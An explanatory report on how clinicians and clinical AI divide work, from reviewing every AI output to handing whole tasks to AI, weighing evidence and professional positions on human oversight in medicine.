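# Clinicians and AI: checking every output or handing over whole tasks

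## How clinicians and AI can share clinical work

Clinical AI is software that does part of the work of caring for patients, such as writing up a visit, reading a scan, suggesting a diagnosis or answering a patient's question. Lawton, Porter and Habli recount in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (2025) that medicine adopted simple versions in the 1980s and 1990s. These "expert systems" applied if-then rules from human specialists to tasks such as estimating the risk of a heart attack. Many newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can converse, summarise, translate and draft. Unlike a risk calculator, an LLM can do part of nearly every step of a visit, so somebody has to decide which steps to give it and when a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients) looks at the result.

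The usual answer is to keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or correct the AI's output before it takes effect. Not everyone expects that to last. Pifer Parduhn reports in *AI is coming for primary care* (2026) that experts at a health technology conference in November 2026 predicted AI would replace primary care doctors or let them manage more patients.

### One visit, step by step

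Suppose a woman of 58 sees her primary care doctor about a dry cough that has lasted six weeks. She takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and she reads Spanish more easily than English. The doctor asks about the cough, her past illnesses and her medicines (the history), listens to her chest (the examination), works out the likely cause (the diagnosis) and decides what to do (the plan). The doctor then writes a note for the medical record, take-home instructions for the patient, and replies to her messages over the following week. Lisinopril belongs to a class of drugs that give some people a persistent dry cough. A doctor can easily miss this, but the usual remedy is simply to switch to a different blood-pressure drug.

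AI already has a part in most of these steps. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline is that over 80% use AI professionally, but that figure takes in 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers; 72% named at least one use in their own practice. These were the commonest:

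| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

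Most of this shared work is reading and writing around the visit. Vendors are building tools for it into the patient record. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with a tool from the records company Epic that pulls insights from patient records for office visits, according to Hughes (2026) in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*.

History-taking does not appear among those common uses, but health systems have started to give it to AI. K Health sells software that collects a patient's history and symptoms before the physician joins. *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) lists Mayo Clinic, Mass General Brigham, Cedars-Sinai and Penn Medicine among K Health's partners, with a service at Tampa General Hospital to follow in early 2027. A Google chatbot also took histories from 98 real patients while physicians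 watched every chat, as Live Well News reported in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). For the treatment plan, Utah is running a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions. AI has been used least in the physical examination, which is not among the ten uses that physicians in the American Medical Association's survey most expected to have by the end of 2026.

### The AI drafts and the clinician reviews every output

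Clinicians can work with the same AI software in several ways. The most common is review of every output, the strictest form of human in the loop, in which a clinician checks each note, message, reading or recommendation that the AI produces. For example, a program listens to the visit and drafts the note, and other tools propose a diagnosis and plan, write the take-home instructions in Spanish, and draft replies to the patient's follow-up messages. The doctor reads, corrects and signs each item before it goes into the record or out to the patient. Decision-support tools mostly work the same way, as Lawton and colleagues describe them. The tool recommends a treatment, and the clinician talks to the patient and decides whether to act on the recommendation.

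If the draft reads "bronchitis, prescribe an antibiotic", the doctor is well placed to stop it, having seen the patient and her medicine list, and is almost the only person who can. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal body, calls the clinician in this position "the final filter". But a doctor's approval is only as useful as the doctor's ability to judge the item, and a doctor who reads no Spanish can approve the Spanish instructions without being able to check them.

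### The clinician decides first and the AI checks

The clinician can also work first and have the AI check. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, described by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The clinician types the history, diagnosis or prescription into the record as usual. When the clinician leaves a field, an LLM reviews the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell icon that the clinician may open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the decision remains the clinician's. If our patient's doctor enters bronchitis and an antibiotic, a red warning may appear while the patient is still in the room. The paper gives a similar example, in which a red flag led a clinician to remove an unnecessary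 antibiotic.

Here the AI can point out an error, but only the clinician can correct it. If the AI wrongly shows green, the patient is roughly as well off as she would have been without it, unless the doctor has come to rely on the green tick. If it wrongly shows red, the doctor loses time and might abandon a sound decision. Timing also matters. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but found that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was uncomfortable taking them back.

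### The AI sorts cases and the clinician sees some of them

In selective review, a clinician receives only the cases or outputs that a rule or a model marks as needing review. For example, a patient might describe her cough on a clinic's website instead of coming in. Software reads the form and either passes it to a doctor or marks it as routine, in which case she gets standard advice about coughs. The best-known use of selective review is in cancer screening, where software can pick out the scans that need a second reader.

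The doctor sees the forwarded forms before any advice goes out and can stop errors there. Nobody checks the routine forms unless the clinic audits a sample afterwards. Whether the doctor can catch an error in time therefore depends on the sorting rule and the information it uses. If the form has no question about medicines, no rule can forward this woman's case because of her lisinopril. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made this point about Utah's prescription pilot: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

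### The AI does a whole subtask and a clinician approves it once

A clinic can also give the AI a whole subtask and have the clinician use the result without redoing or checking each part, which is called handover or offloading. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google built the most fully worked-out design for this, a system named g-AMIE, and tested it on actors playing patients in 60 scenarios (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025).

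Our patient would chat with the system by text, perhaps late in the evening. It first collects a general history, then lists candidate diagnoses and asks questions that could tell them apart. At the end, it summarises what she has said and lets her correct or add to the summary. A second program checks every reply before she sees it and removes individualised medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment or tests, specific to her case. After the chat, the system drafts a message to her and a note in the standard four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements, examination and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The next morning, a doctor sees the transcript, note and message side by side, makes any necessary edits, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient directly.

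In asynchronous oversight, a clinician reviews the AI's completed work later, before any diagnosis or plan reaches the patient. The patient has one chance to catch an error, in the summary, and the doctor has one after that. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the written record prompts the doctor to think of a question the AI never asked. One note that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce from their study didn't mention that the patient might need to be admitted to hospital. Omissions are easier to correct in K Health's version, because the physician goes on to meet the patient and can ask more questions.

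Sorting divides the work by case, and handing over history-taking divides it by step. Both are forms of role separation, in which AI and clinician take different cases or steps. Some researchers propose role separation as the general rule for clinical AI.

### The AI acts alone

Suppose that three months later the woman still has the cough and her lisinopril is running out. In Utah, she could request a renewal on a website run by Doctronic, which operates under a state programme that waives certain laws for AI companies. She picks her medicine from a list of about 190, which includes blood-pressure drugs, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that she has a valid prescription and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to her pharmacy. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) adds that requests needing more attention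 go to one of the company's doctors, so doctors still review selected requests.

In the fully automatic version, no clinician reviews the patient's request before it reaches the pharmacy. If the AI's questions don't reveal her cough, or she doesn't connect it with the pill, she gets up to 90 more days of the drug that causes it unless she or the pharmacist intervenes. Even if the AI identified the cause, it could only refer her to a doctor, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions or changing a treatment plan. How much the AI should know about her is still open to debate. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records for the pilot.

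So far this arrangement is mostly still a plan. The pilot moves through stages separately for each group of medicines. Physicians must check 250 renewals before the pharmacy receives them, then another 1,000 after they have gone out, and only then does the AI work by itself. In July 2026 human doctors were still reviewing every order. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. These figures don't show how many of those, if any, reached a pharmacy before a physician reviewed them.

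### The human supervisor, an idea from engineering

Medicine borrowed the idea of a person supervising a machine from chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automated the routine control and left an operator to watch for trouble and take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problems with this arrangement. She pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Experiments on attention had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She added that making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

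AHRQ applies this concern to medicine, calling it vigilance decrement. If an AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less watchful and miss the few errors it does make. The comparison is loose, because Bainbridge's operators watched dials, while a doctor editing a draft note is actively working. The half-hour figure should therefore not be applied to editing notes. But in both cases, a reliable machine makes people less attentive.

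### Terms for judging the pair

Clinicians can make two opposite mistakes with an AI. Automation bias is accepting an automated output that one should have rejected, such as signing the bronchitis draft. Time pressure and heavy workloads make it more likely, according to AHRQ. Automation neglect is discounting or ignoring an output that was right. Penda saw this with an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that when Penda's staff reviewed a sample of cases, they found many in which clinicians had not acted on correct and usable advice. Correcting one mistake can worsen the other, since a doctor who learns to distrust the software will reject more of its good drafts along with the bad ones.

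Two rates measure how a clinician's review changes the accuracy of an AI's outputs. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. The false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the clinician changes for the worse. For example, an AI might be right in 90 out of 100 cases. If the clinician corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers, the catch rate is 40%. If the clinician also makes 9 of the 90 right answers wrong, the false override rate is 10%. Together, they are right in 90 + 4 − 9 = 85 cases.

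Whether the pair's score of 85 is good depends on the comparison. If the clinician alone would have scored 75, the pair shows augmentation, which means the clinician does better with AI than without it. Complementarity, also called synergy, requires the pair to beat the better of the two working alone, and this pair does not because the AI alone scored 90. Augmentation matters to a hospital choosing between AI help and no AI, while complementarity matters when the hospital is deciding whether the clinician should review the AI's work at all.

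If the AI is right in a share a of cases, review reduces the number of errors only when the catch rate (the share of AI errors the reviewer corrects) divided by the false override rate (the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes) exceeds a/(1 − a). At 90% accuracy, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate, and at 99%, more than 99 times. If Bainbridge was right about attention, the catch rate also tends to fall as the AI gets better. This calculation counts all errors equally, but one missed cancer matters more than many needless edits, so a reviewer who catches the serious mistakes can be worth having even if review increases the total number of errors.

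It also leaves out the clinician's time. Review burden is the time and attention a clinician spends reading, checking and editing AI output, including the items that needed no change. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with a computer's help than without it. The operator was still making all the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

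## The case for having a clinician check every output

By that arithmetic, checking a very accurate AI can do more harm than good. The organisations that represent health professionals still want clinicians to check. In October 2025 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted a principle called "physician-in-the-loop", under which a licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care (WMA, 2025).

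Other bodies ask for looser oversight. The World Health Professions Alliance represents 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. Its *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards* (2026) calls for rules under which licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority". A clinician can have that authority to overrule the AI without reading everything it writes. In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies that treat AI as an "assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The World Health Organization also wants medical decisions left ultimately to humans, according to Diplomatic Courier.

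The professional bodies represent people whose work AI might replace, so they have a stake in the answer. Their argument can still be right. No single document lays it out in this order, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI makes mistakes that look like correct work.
2. The clinician has information about the patient that the AI lacks.
3. Some medical harm is permanent.
4. Patients and courts need a person who answers for what happened.
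5. Nobody finds an error without looking for it.

Therefore a clinician should look at every output before it affects the patient. The claim about accountability is moral and legal, but the other four are empirical, so evidence could show that any of them is false for a particular tool.

### Mistakes that look like correct work

An LLM writes just as fluently when it is wrong. A draft that wrongly attributes the woman's cough to bronchitis has the same layout and confident tone as one that correctly attributes it to her lisinopril. In UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI*, Courtney Lyles, who directs a health policy research centre at the University of California, Davis, warns of outputs that "sound convincing but are incomplete, biased or unsafe".

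According to the same interview, UC Davis Health tested an AI scribe, which drafts the visit note from a recording, and found that 94.7% of notes were free from significant errors. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day gets about one note a day with a significant error, and has to read all 20 to find it. The scribe programme began in 2024, and newer software may do better. Few people dispute that AI makes such mistakes, but a hospital has to measure how often each tool it buys makes them.

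If a mistake looks like correct work, the reviewer may also miss it, even when reading the draft carefully, so the reviewer needs something to compare the draft with.

### What the clinician can see

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, describes a case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the extra fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

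The account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment on the specific case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* also lists it only as a reported event that clinicians averted. If it happened as Hart tells it, the first human check failed when the charge nurse passed the order on. The patient escaped harm because a second person examined her and was willing to refuse the order. The alert may have been correct about sepsis, since the danger came from the standard treatment that followed it. A reviewer who had only judged whether the alert was plausible would probably have let it through.

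Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, argues more generally in the same article that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out much that doctors and nurses notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Doctors may also know better what a patient can actually do. In the Boston clinic where Google's chatbot took patients' histories, the doctors' plans were more practical than the AI's.

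How much more the clinician knows about the patient depends on the arrangement, though. A doctor who reads a chat transcript the next morning has no more information about the patient than the AI had. AHRQ adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a doctor whose notes come from a scribe may recall less about the patient. Sometimes software finds information the clinician doesn't have. Scientific American also tells of a Stanford physician who credited a record-searching tool with finding critical information buried in a cancer patient's file. And a hospital could presumably design a sepsis alert that checks the record for dialysis. Clinicians do have information that many of today's tools lack, but better access to data would reduce that advantage.

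### Permanent harm

An operation based on a wrong diagnosis can't be undone, unlike a wrong billing code, which a clinic can easily correct a week later. When an AI output could lead to irreversible harm, a clinician has to check it before anyone acts on it, because a monthly audit may improve the software but comes too late for the patient.

This is a strong reason to review some outputs but a weak one to review all of them, because the harm a mistake can do varies so much by task. Waiting for review can also cause permanent harm. Early treatment is critical in sepsis, and a patient with sepsis could die while an alert waits for a doctor's approval. Reviewing urgent outputs is justified only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

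### A person who answers for it

The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician". Software cannot lose a licence, apologise to a family or explain itself to a court. AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* covers a policy that would bar software from holding a licence at all. If no named person is responsible, an injured patient may have no way to seek redress. Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare* reports that only 8% of countries have liability standards for health AI.

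Most people on either side of this debate would probably agree that a person should answer for a medical decision, though no experiment can settle that. But this is a weak argument for checking each output, because doctors act on blood counts from automatic analysers every day without recounting the cells, and the laboratory still answers for its machines. Someone could answer for an AI in the same way, by choosing it, testing it and deciding when to switch it off. The professional bodies don't hold the clinician who signs solely responsible either. The WMA wants developers and healthcare organisations to share liability, and in October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among the parties, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*.

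There is also a risk that the signature becomes the whole point, so that the patient gets someone to blame and no extra protection.

### Errors nobody looks for

UC Davis Health knows how often its AI scribe made significant errors only because researchers reviewed the notes. Many US hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when evaluations showed that it fell well short of the accuracy in its marketing, according to Scientific American. Epic replies that patients did better in studies of the model in clinical use, and that its second version is an improvement.

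Lyles applies this reasoning to bias, meaning that a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. In her study with Google, a panel of two clinicians, a user-experience researcher, two social scientists and four developers examined models that predict diseases and body measurements from eye photographs and chest X-rays. A second program generated altered versions of the images to show which visible features changed a model's prediction. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which Lyles co-wrote and Google funded, describes the method.

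One model associated eyeliner with low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The clinicians suggested that this was because menstruation can cause anaemia, and people who menstruate are more likely to wear eye make-up. The social scientists asked whether the pattern would hold in a different set of patients, such as women only, or people with a wider range of skin tones. Another model was more likely to call a chest X-ray abnormal if the image looked overexposed. The panel pointed out that exposure can depend on the angle from which staff take the picture, which can depend on whether the patient can stand. The model may therefore have been detecting how frail the patient was, as well as anything wrong in the chest.

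This study is a good argument for expert review of a model before hospitals adopt it, but a much weaker one for review of every output. Lyles presents it as a reason to keep a human in the loop, but the panel reviewed the models themselves, not individual results on their way to patients. A radiologist checking one X-ray at a time would find an "abnormal" label on a bedridden patient reasonable. Unequal performance becomes visible only when somebody compares many patients. Even then, the clinicians first gave a plausible medical explanation for the eyeliner result, and it took people from other fields to question it. Bennett and colleagues caution that the panel's explanations are hypotheses that still need testing.

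Another gap in the premise is that a clinician can look for an error and still miss it. AHRQ notes that the human-in-the-loop model relies on people being effective and consistent reviewers, which they aren't always. For example, a doctor who already suspects bronchitis may read a draft with that diagnosis less critically. The whole argument depends on how many errors clinicians actually catch, which is a separate empirical question.

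Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that human-in-the-loop AI does better than either full automation or clinicians alone. Their paper is a narrative review, which discusses studies without pooling their results. It also excluded studies that looked only at fully automated AI, so it is a poor basis for saying that automation does worse.

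### Every output always, or until the AI has earned less

The position has two versions. In the strong version, a clinician checks every output permanently. In the weaker version, a clinician does so only until evidence shows that a particular system needs less checking.

The WMA's definition of physician-in-the-loop is the strong version, in which a physician reviews all outputs. Yet in the preamble to the same statement, the WMA accepts that "in specific, well-defined tasks AI may perform independently", under human accountability. It doesn't list those tasks or explain how they fit with its definition. It may mean work that doesn't affect care, such as booking appointments.

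The AMA's statements leave more room for the weaker version. In August 2026 it still maintained that humans must remain in the loop, as Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Its October framework says that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The framework therefore does not rule out such authority permanently. In June, AMA delegates had also voted to seek laws under which autonomous tools work "at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable safety data, as Henry (2026) describes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. A physician could direct an AI to renew a patient's prescriptions without reading each renewal. WHO guidance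 quoted by Diplomatic Courier likewise suggests that health services might "vary the level of human discretion".

The two versions need different things from the same premises:

| Premise | The strong version needs | The weaker version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes look like correct work | Serious mistakes in every task, however good the AI becomes | An unknown error rate in a new tool |
| The clinician has extra information | Extra information about every output | Extra information during the trial period |
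| Some harm is permanent | A risk of such harm from every output | More evidence where the possible harm is greater |
| A person must answer | A person who has checked each output | A person who answers for the system |
| Nobody finds errors without looking | No other way to find them in time | Full checks at first, samples afterwards |

The strong version of the case, that a clinician should check every output of every task, is hard to defend because a single low-risk task in which the AI rarely errs is a counterexample. The weaker version, that a clinician should check every output until there is enough evidence that the AI is safe at that task, has to specify how much evidence is enough. For example, if physicians in Utah's prescription pilot found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 requests for one group of medicines, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because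 a tool with that rate would produce no dangerous renewals in 250 requests about 5% of the time. After another 1,000 requests with no dangerous renewals, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400. Both figures assume that the reviewers would have noticed a dangerous renewal.

Physician associations have opposed removing human oversight in Utah. But in a passage about the pilot that Henry quotes, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked for assurance that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care". Evidence could meet that demand. The WMA warns that an AI's performance can drift as medical practice changes or new kinds of patients arrive, so the evidence would have to be kept up to date, and a system that needed less review one year might need more the next.

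### What the position asks of a clinic

For the woman with the cough, the strong version means that her doctor reviews every output indefinitely, and that someone who can read Spanish and judge the medical content checks her instructions. Under the weaker version, her clinic starts with the same checks and drops one only when its own results justify it.

Either way, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse, as Hart did. The WMA wants clinicians to be able to question and override the AI, and wants hospitals to keep records comparing its recommendations with the final decisions. A hospital could then use those records, and a later judgement of who was right, to calculate its catch rate and false override rate. The AMA recommends training before anyone uses AI in the medical record. Doctors must also stay skilled enough to judge the AI's output, so the WMA recommends regular practice, including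 simulations, and written procedures for when the AI is unavailable. Patients should be able to ask for a human-only assessment where feasible.

These reviews take clinicians' time. The WMA also says that physicians need protection from "unnecessary cognitive load", but it doesn't estimate how long the reviews would take or say what other work clinicians should cut back to make time for them.

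## The case for dividing the work instead

Another option is to give clinicians less to check. In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued for this in an editorial in the journal *Radiology*. The usual plan had been for a radiologist and an AI to examine the same scan, with the radiologist judging the AI's findings. Rajpurkar and Topol proposed giving each a separate part of the job, an approach called role separation.

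Their main reason is that radiologists sometimes defer to the AI when it is wrong (automation bias) and sometimes dismiss it when it is right (automation neglect). "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), an announcement from RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal. Topol added that several recent studies had not found the expected synergy between physicians and generative AI, though it was too early to judge definitively.

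A radiologist who reads every scan with an AI has to decide each time whether to believe it. Under role separation, the hospital decides in advance whether to rely on the AI for a whole type of task or case. It can base that decision on results from thousands of patients, which are a much better guide to the AI's reliability than anything visible in one scan. But if the hospital decides wrongly, the mistake affects every case of that type.

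### Three ways to divide a radiologist's work

In the AI-first model, the AI does the first stage and the radiologist takes over. For example, before a radiologist reads an abdominal CT scan, software could search the patient's record and report that she had a bowel tumour removed four years ago. Rajpurkar also suggests that a trauma centre could have AI go first on chest X-rays overnight. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol think AI must get substantially better at handling context before hospitals can use this model widely.

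In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan and dictates detailed findings, then the AI condenses them into the short "impression" at the end of the report, with diagnoses and recommendations for follow-up. Somebody still has to check the impression, but this is easier for radiologists when it summarises their own findings, because they know what should be in it. Rajpurkar suggests that the trauma centre could switch to this model when it is teaching residents (doctors training in a specialty).

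Rajpurkar and Topol favour the third model, case allocation. Software sorts scans by how complex and clear-cut they are. The AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. In the simplest version, the AI clears normal scans and forwards only the abnormal ones to radiologists. A hospital could also assign readers by risk, for instance two radiologists to a high-risk mammogram and one to a low-risk one.

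Of the three forms of role separation, only case allocation leaves some scans with no human reader, so the approach is less radical than it may sound. Role separation doesn't eliminate automation bias, because radiologists would still work with the AI on shared cases.

Normal screening scans are the obvious ones to hand over first because an AI's negative results are more reliable where a disease is rare, as Nina Kottler, a radiologist at the company Radiology Partners, explains in Orenstein's *Getting Along With AI* (2025). Suppose 50 women out of 10,000 have breast cancer, and an AI correctly classifies 90% of the scans with cancer and 90% of those without. It clears 8,960 scans, of which 5 show cancer, or about one in 1,800. Now suppose an emergency department uses an equally accurate AI to look for a condition that 3,000 out of 10,000 patients have. It clears 6,600 patients, of whom 300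 have the condition, or one in 22.

The screening figure looks better than it should because nearly all the women were healthy. The AI still missed a tenth of the cancers, and under case allocation no radiologist would look at those scans. Before handing scans over to the AI, a hospital needs to know what share of cancers its own radiologists miss.

### What Rajpurkar and Topol ask for first

In their editorial, they call for pilot programmes before hospitals adopt any of this. The pilots would measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, with the results shared openly. They also want a way to certify AI systems for clinical use. Rajpurkar thinks this may need new independent bodies, because judging how a tool fits into a hospital's work goes beyond what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally does.

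Both were also waiting for general medical AI that could prepare cases, draft reports and handle routine tasks while learning how a particular practice works. "We're not there yet," Rajpurkar said. He thinks the turning point will come when such a system can competently manage the range of tasks a senior resident handles.

Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in that turning point. He co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which is building software to detect many conditions in one scan, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. But he also told Orenstein in May 2025 that the evidence on radiologists' biases came from relatively narrow tools, and that broader ones "might completely change this equation" by letting doctor and AI work together in new ways. If so, the main reason for dividing the work between them would be much weaker.

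Topol's later statements leave more room for doctors and AI to work on the same case, though they don't withdraw the proposal. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026), he wrote that the next step in imaging is for AI to produce full reports that supervising physicians can review. He also judged that LLMs were not ready for broad medical use. In March 2026 he was less confident than in 2019 that combining physicians and AI would work best, and he mentioned five studies in which AI alone had outperformed physicians using AI. But he told Warr (2026), in *Healthcare Is AI’s Hardest Test*, "I still think the combination is likely to win out."

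By June 2026, AI was doing something closer to a resident's whole job, at least in simulation. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes MIRA, a system that worked through 500 past emergency cases by questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and choosing treatment. Its diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time, against 78.1% for four board-certified physicians. The cases covered only eight conditions and had clean, complete records. MIRA also worked only with text, not scans, so its results don't show whether AI could do a radiology resident's job. But Topol points out that the underlying model was already obsolete. He wants randomised trials that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together.

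### Critics who would remove the reviewer

Other critics go much further. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the health policy professor Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and colleagues argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five kinds of mental work: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills. Once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, they argue, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse.

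In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel's explanation is that doctors correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. The arithmetic supports him, since even a reviewer who caught every mistake would do more harm than good if they wrongly changed more than about one in 1,000 right answers. MIRA, however, is right 87.8% of the time, so for review to help, the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch has to be only about seven times the share of right answers they wrongly change. Emanuel's argument is therefore much weaker for MIRA than for an AI that almost never errs.

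Whether review helps also depends on what the reviewer knows. Someone with information the AI lacks, like the nurse who had seen the dialysis catheter, can improve on a system that is better than they are on average.

Emanuel and his co-authors predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. He accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and that regulators, courts and insurers have yet to work out how to approve such systems, assign liability for them or pay for them. Some of his co-authors would profit if these institutions did so. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal, another co-author, runs the virtual primary care company Curai Health.

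Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" without real-world studies. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that many of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, rather than whether patients get better. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, for example, AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Ranji's objection applies equally to claims that doctors with AI give better care than doctors without it.

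eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of doctors said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. That shows how hard autonomous AI would be to introduce, but it isn't evidence about how well the AI would work.

### Critics who want others to carry more of the duty

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in The BMJ, is mainly about the position that reviewing AI output puts doctors in, rather than how well they perform. In its example, an endocrinologist (a specialist in hormone disorders) examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it,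 they have to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the patient is harmed and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

A doctor who is paying full attention and is fairly sure the AI is wrong still has a reason to order the biopsy, because overriding the AI takes time and carries legal risk for the doctor, while the patient bears most of the burden of a needless procedure. Training doctors to be more alert would not change that. Role separation could avoid the conflict by having the doctor read the scan and the AI only write the report, but the patient would then lose the AI's warning when the AI was right.

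Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but they often don't regulate the risk scores that hospitals build for their own emergency departments or the general-purpose LLMs used in primary care. When a tool is unregulated, the doctor may be the main safeguard against a badly made product. The BMJ authors think this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Their complaint is a reason to ask more of developers, but not to let the AI act alone.

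In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues criticized human-in-the-loop oversight more broadly in The Lancet. According to the summary reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they call it "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians lack the time and institutional freedom to question an AI properly. They also consider constant human review unrealistic and possibly dangerous in many poorer countries, where each clinician has a very large number of patients.

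Their other reasons concern inequality. AI can spread existing unfairness on a scale no individual doctor could, and a lone reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For example, a tool might work well for women and for Spanish speakers overall, but badly for older women who speak Spanish.

Abulibdeh and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions contribute to an injustice shares responsibility for putting it right. They make three proposals:

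- Clinicians should treat the AI as one voice in a discussion about the patient, an approach they call co-reasoning.
- Communities should own the governance of these systems, with the authority to suspend harmful ones.
- The organisations that design and deploy AI should take on liability that now falls on clinicians.

Co-reasoning is close to the opposite of what Rajpurkar and Topol want. The doctor and the AI think about the same case together, which is where automation bias and automation neglect arise. It would also presumably take longer than a quick approval, although lack of time is one of the complaints in the Lancet paper. The paper's proposals for communities and institutions don't have this problem, and a hospital could adopt them whether or not its doctors review every output.

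The legal scholar Nicholson Price agrees with parts of both camps. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in overseeing AI. According to Michigan Law, his reason is that clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective or both, and he thinks other structures will have to do some of the work. An expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compares the present arrangement to a football team that sends everyone off the pitch except the goalkeeper.

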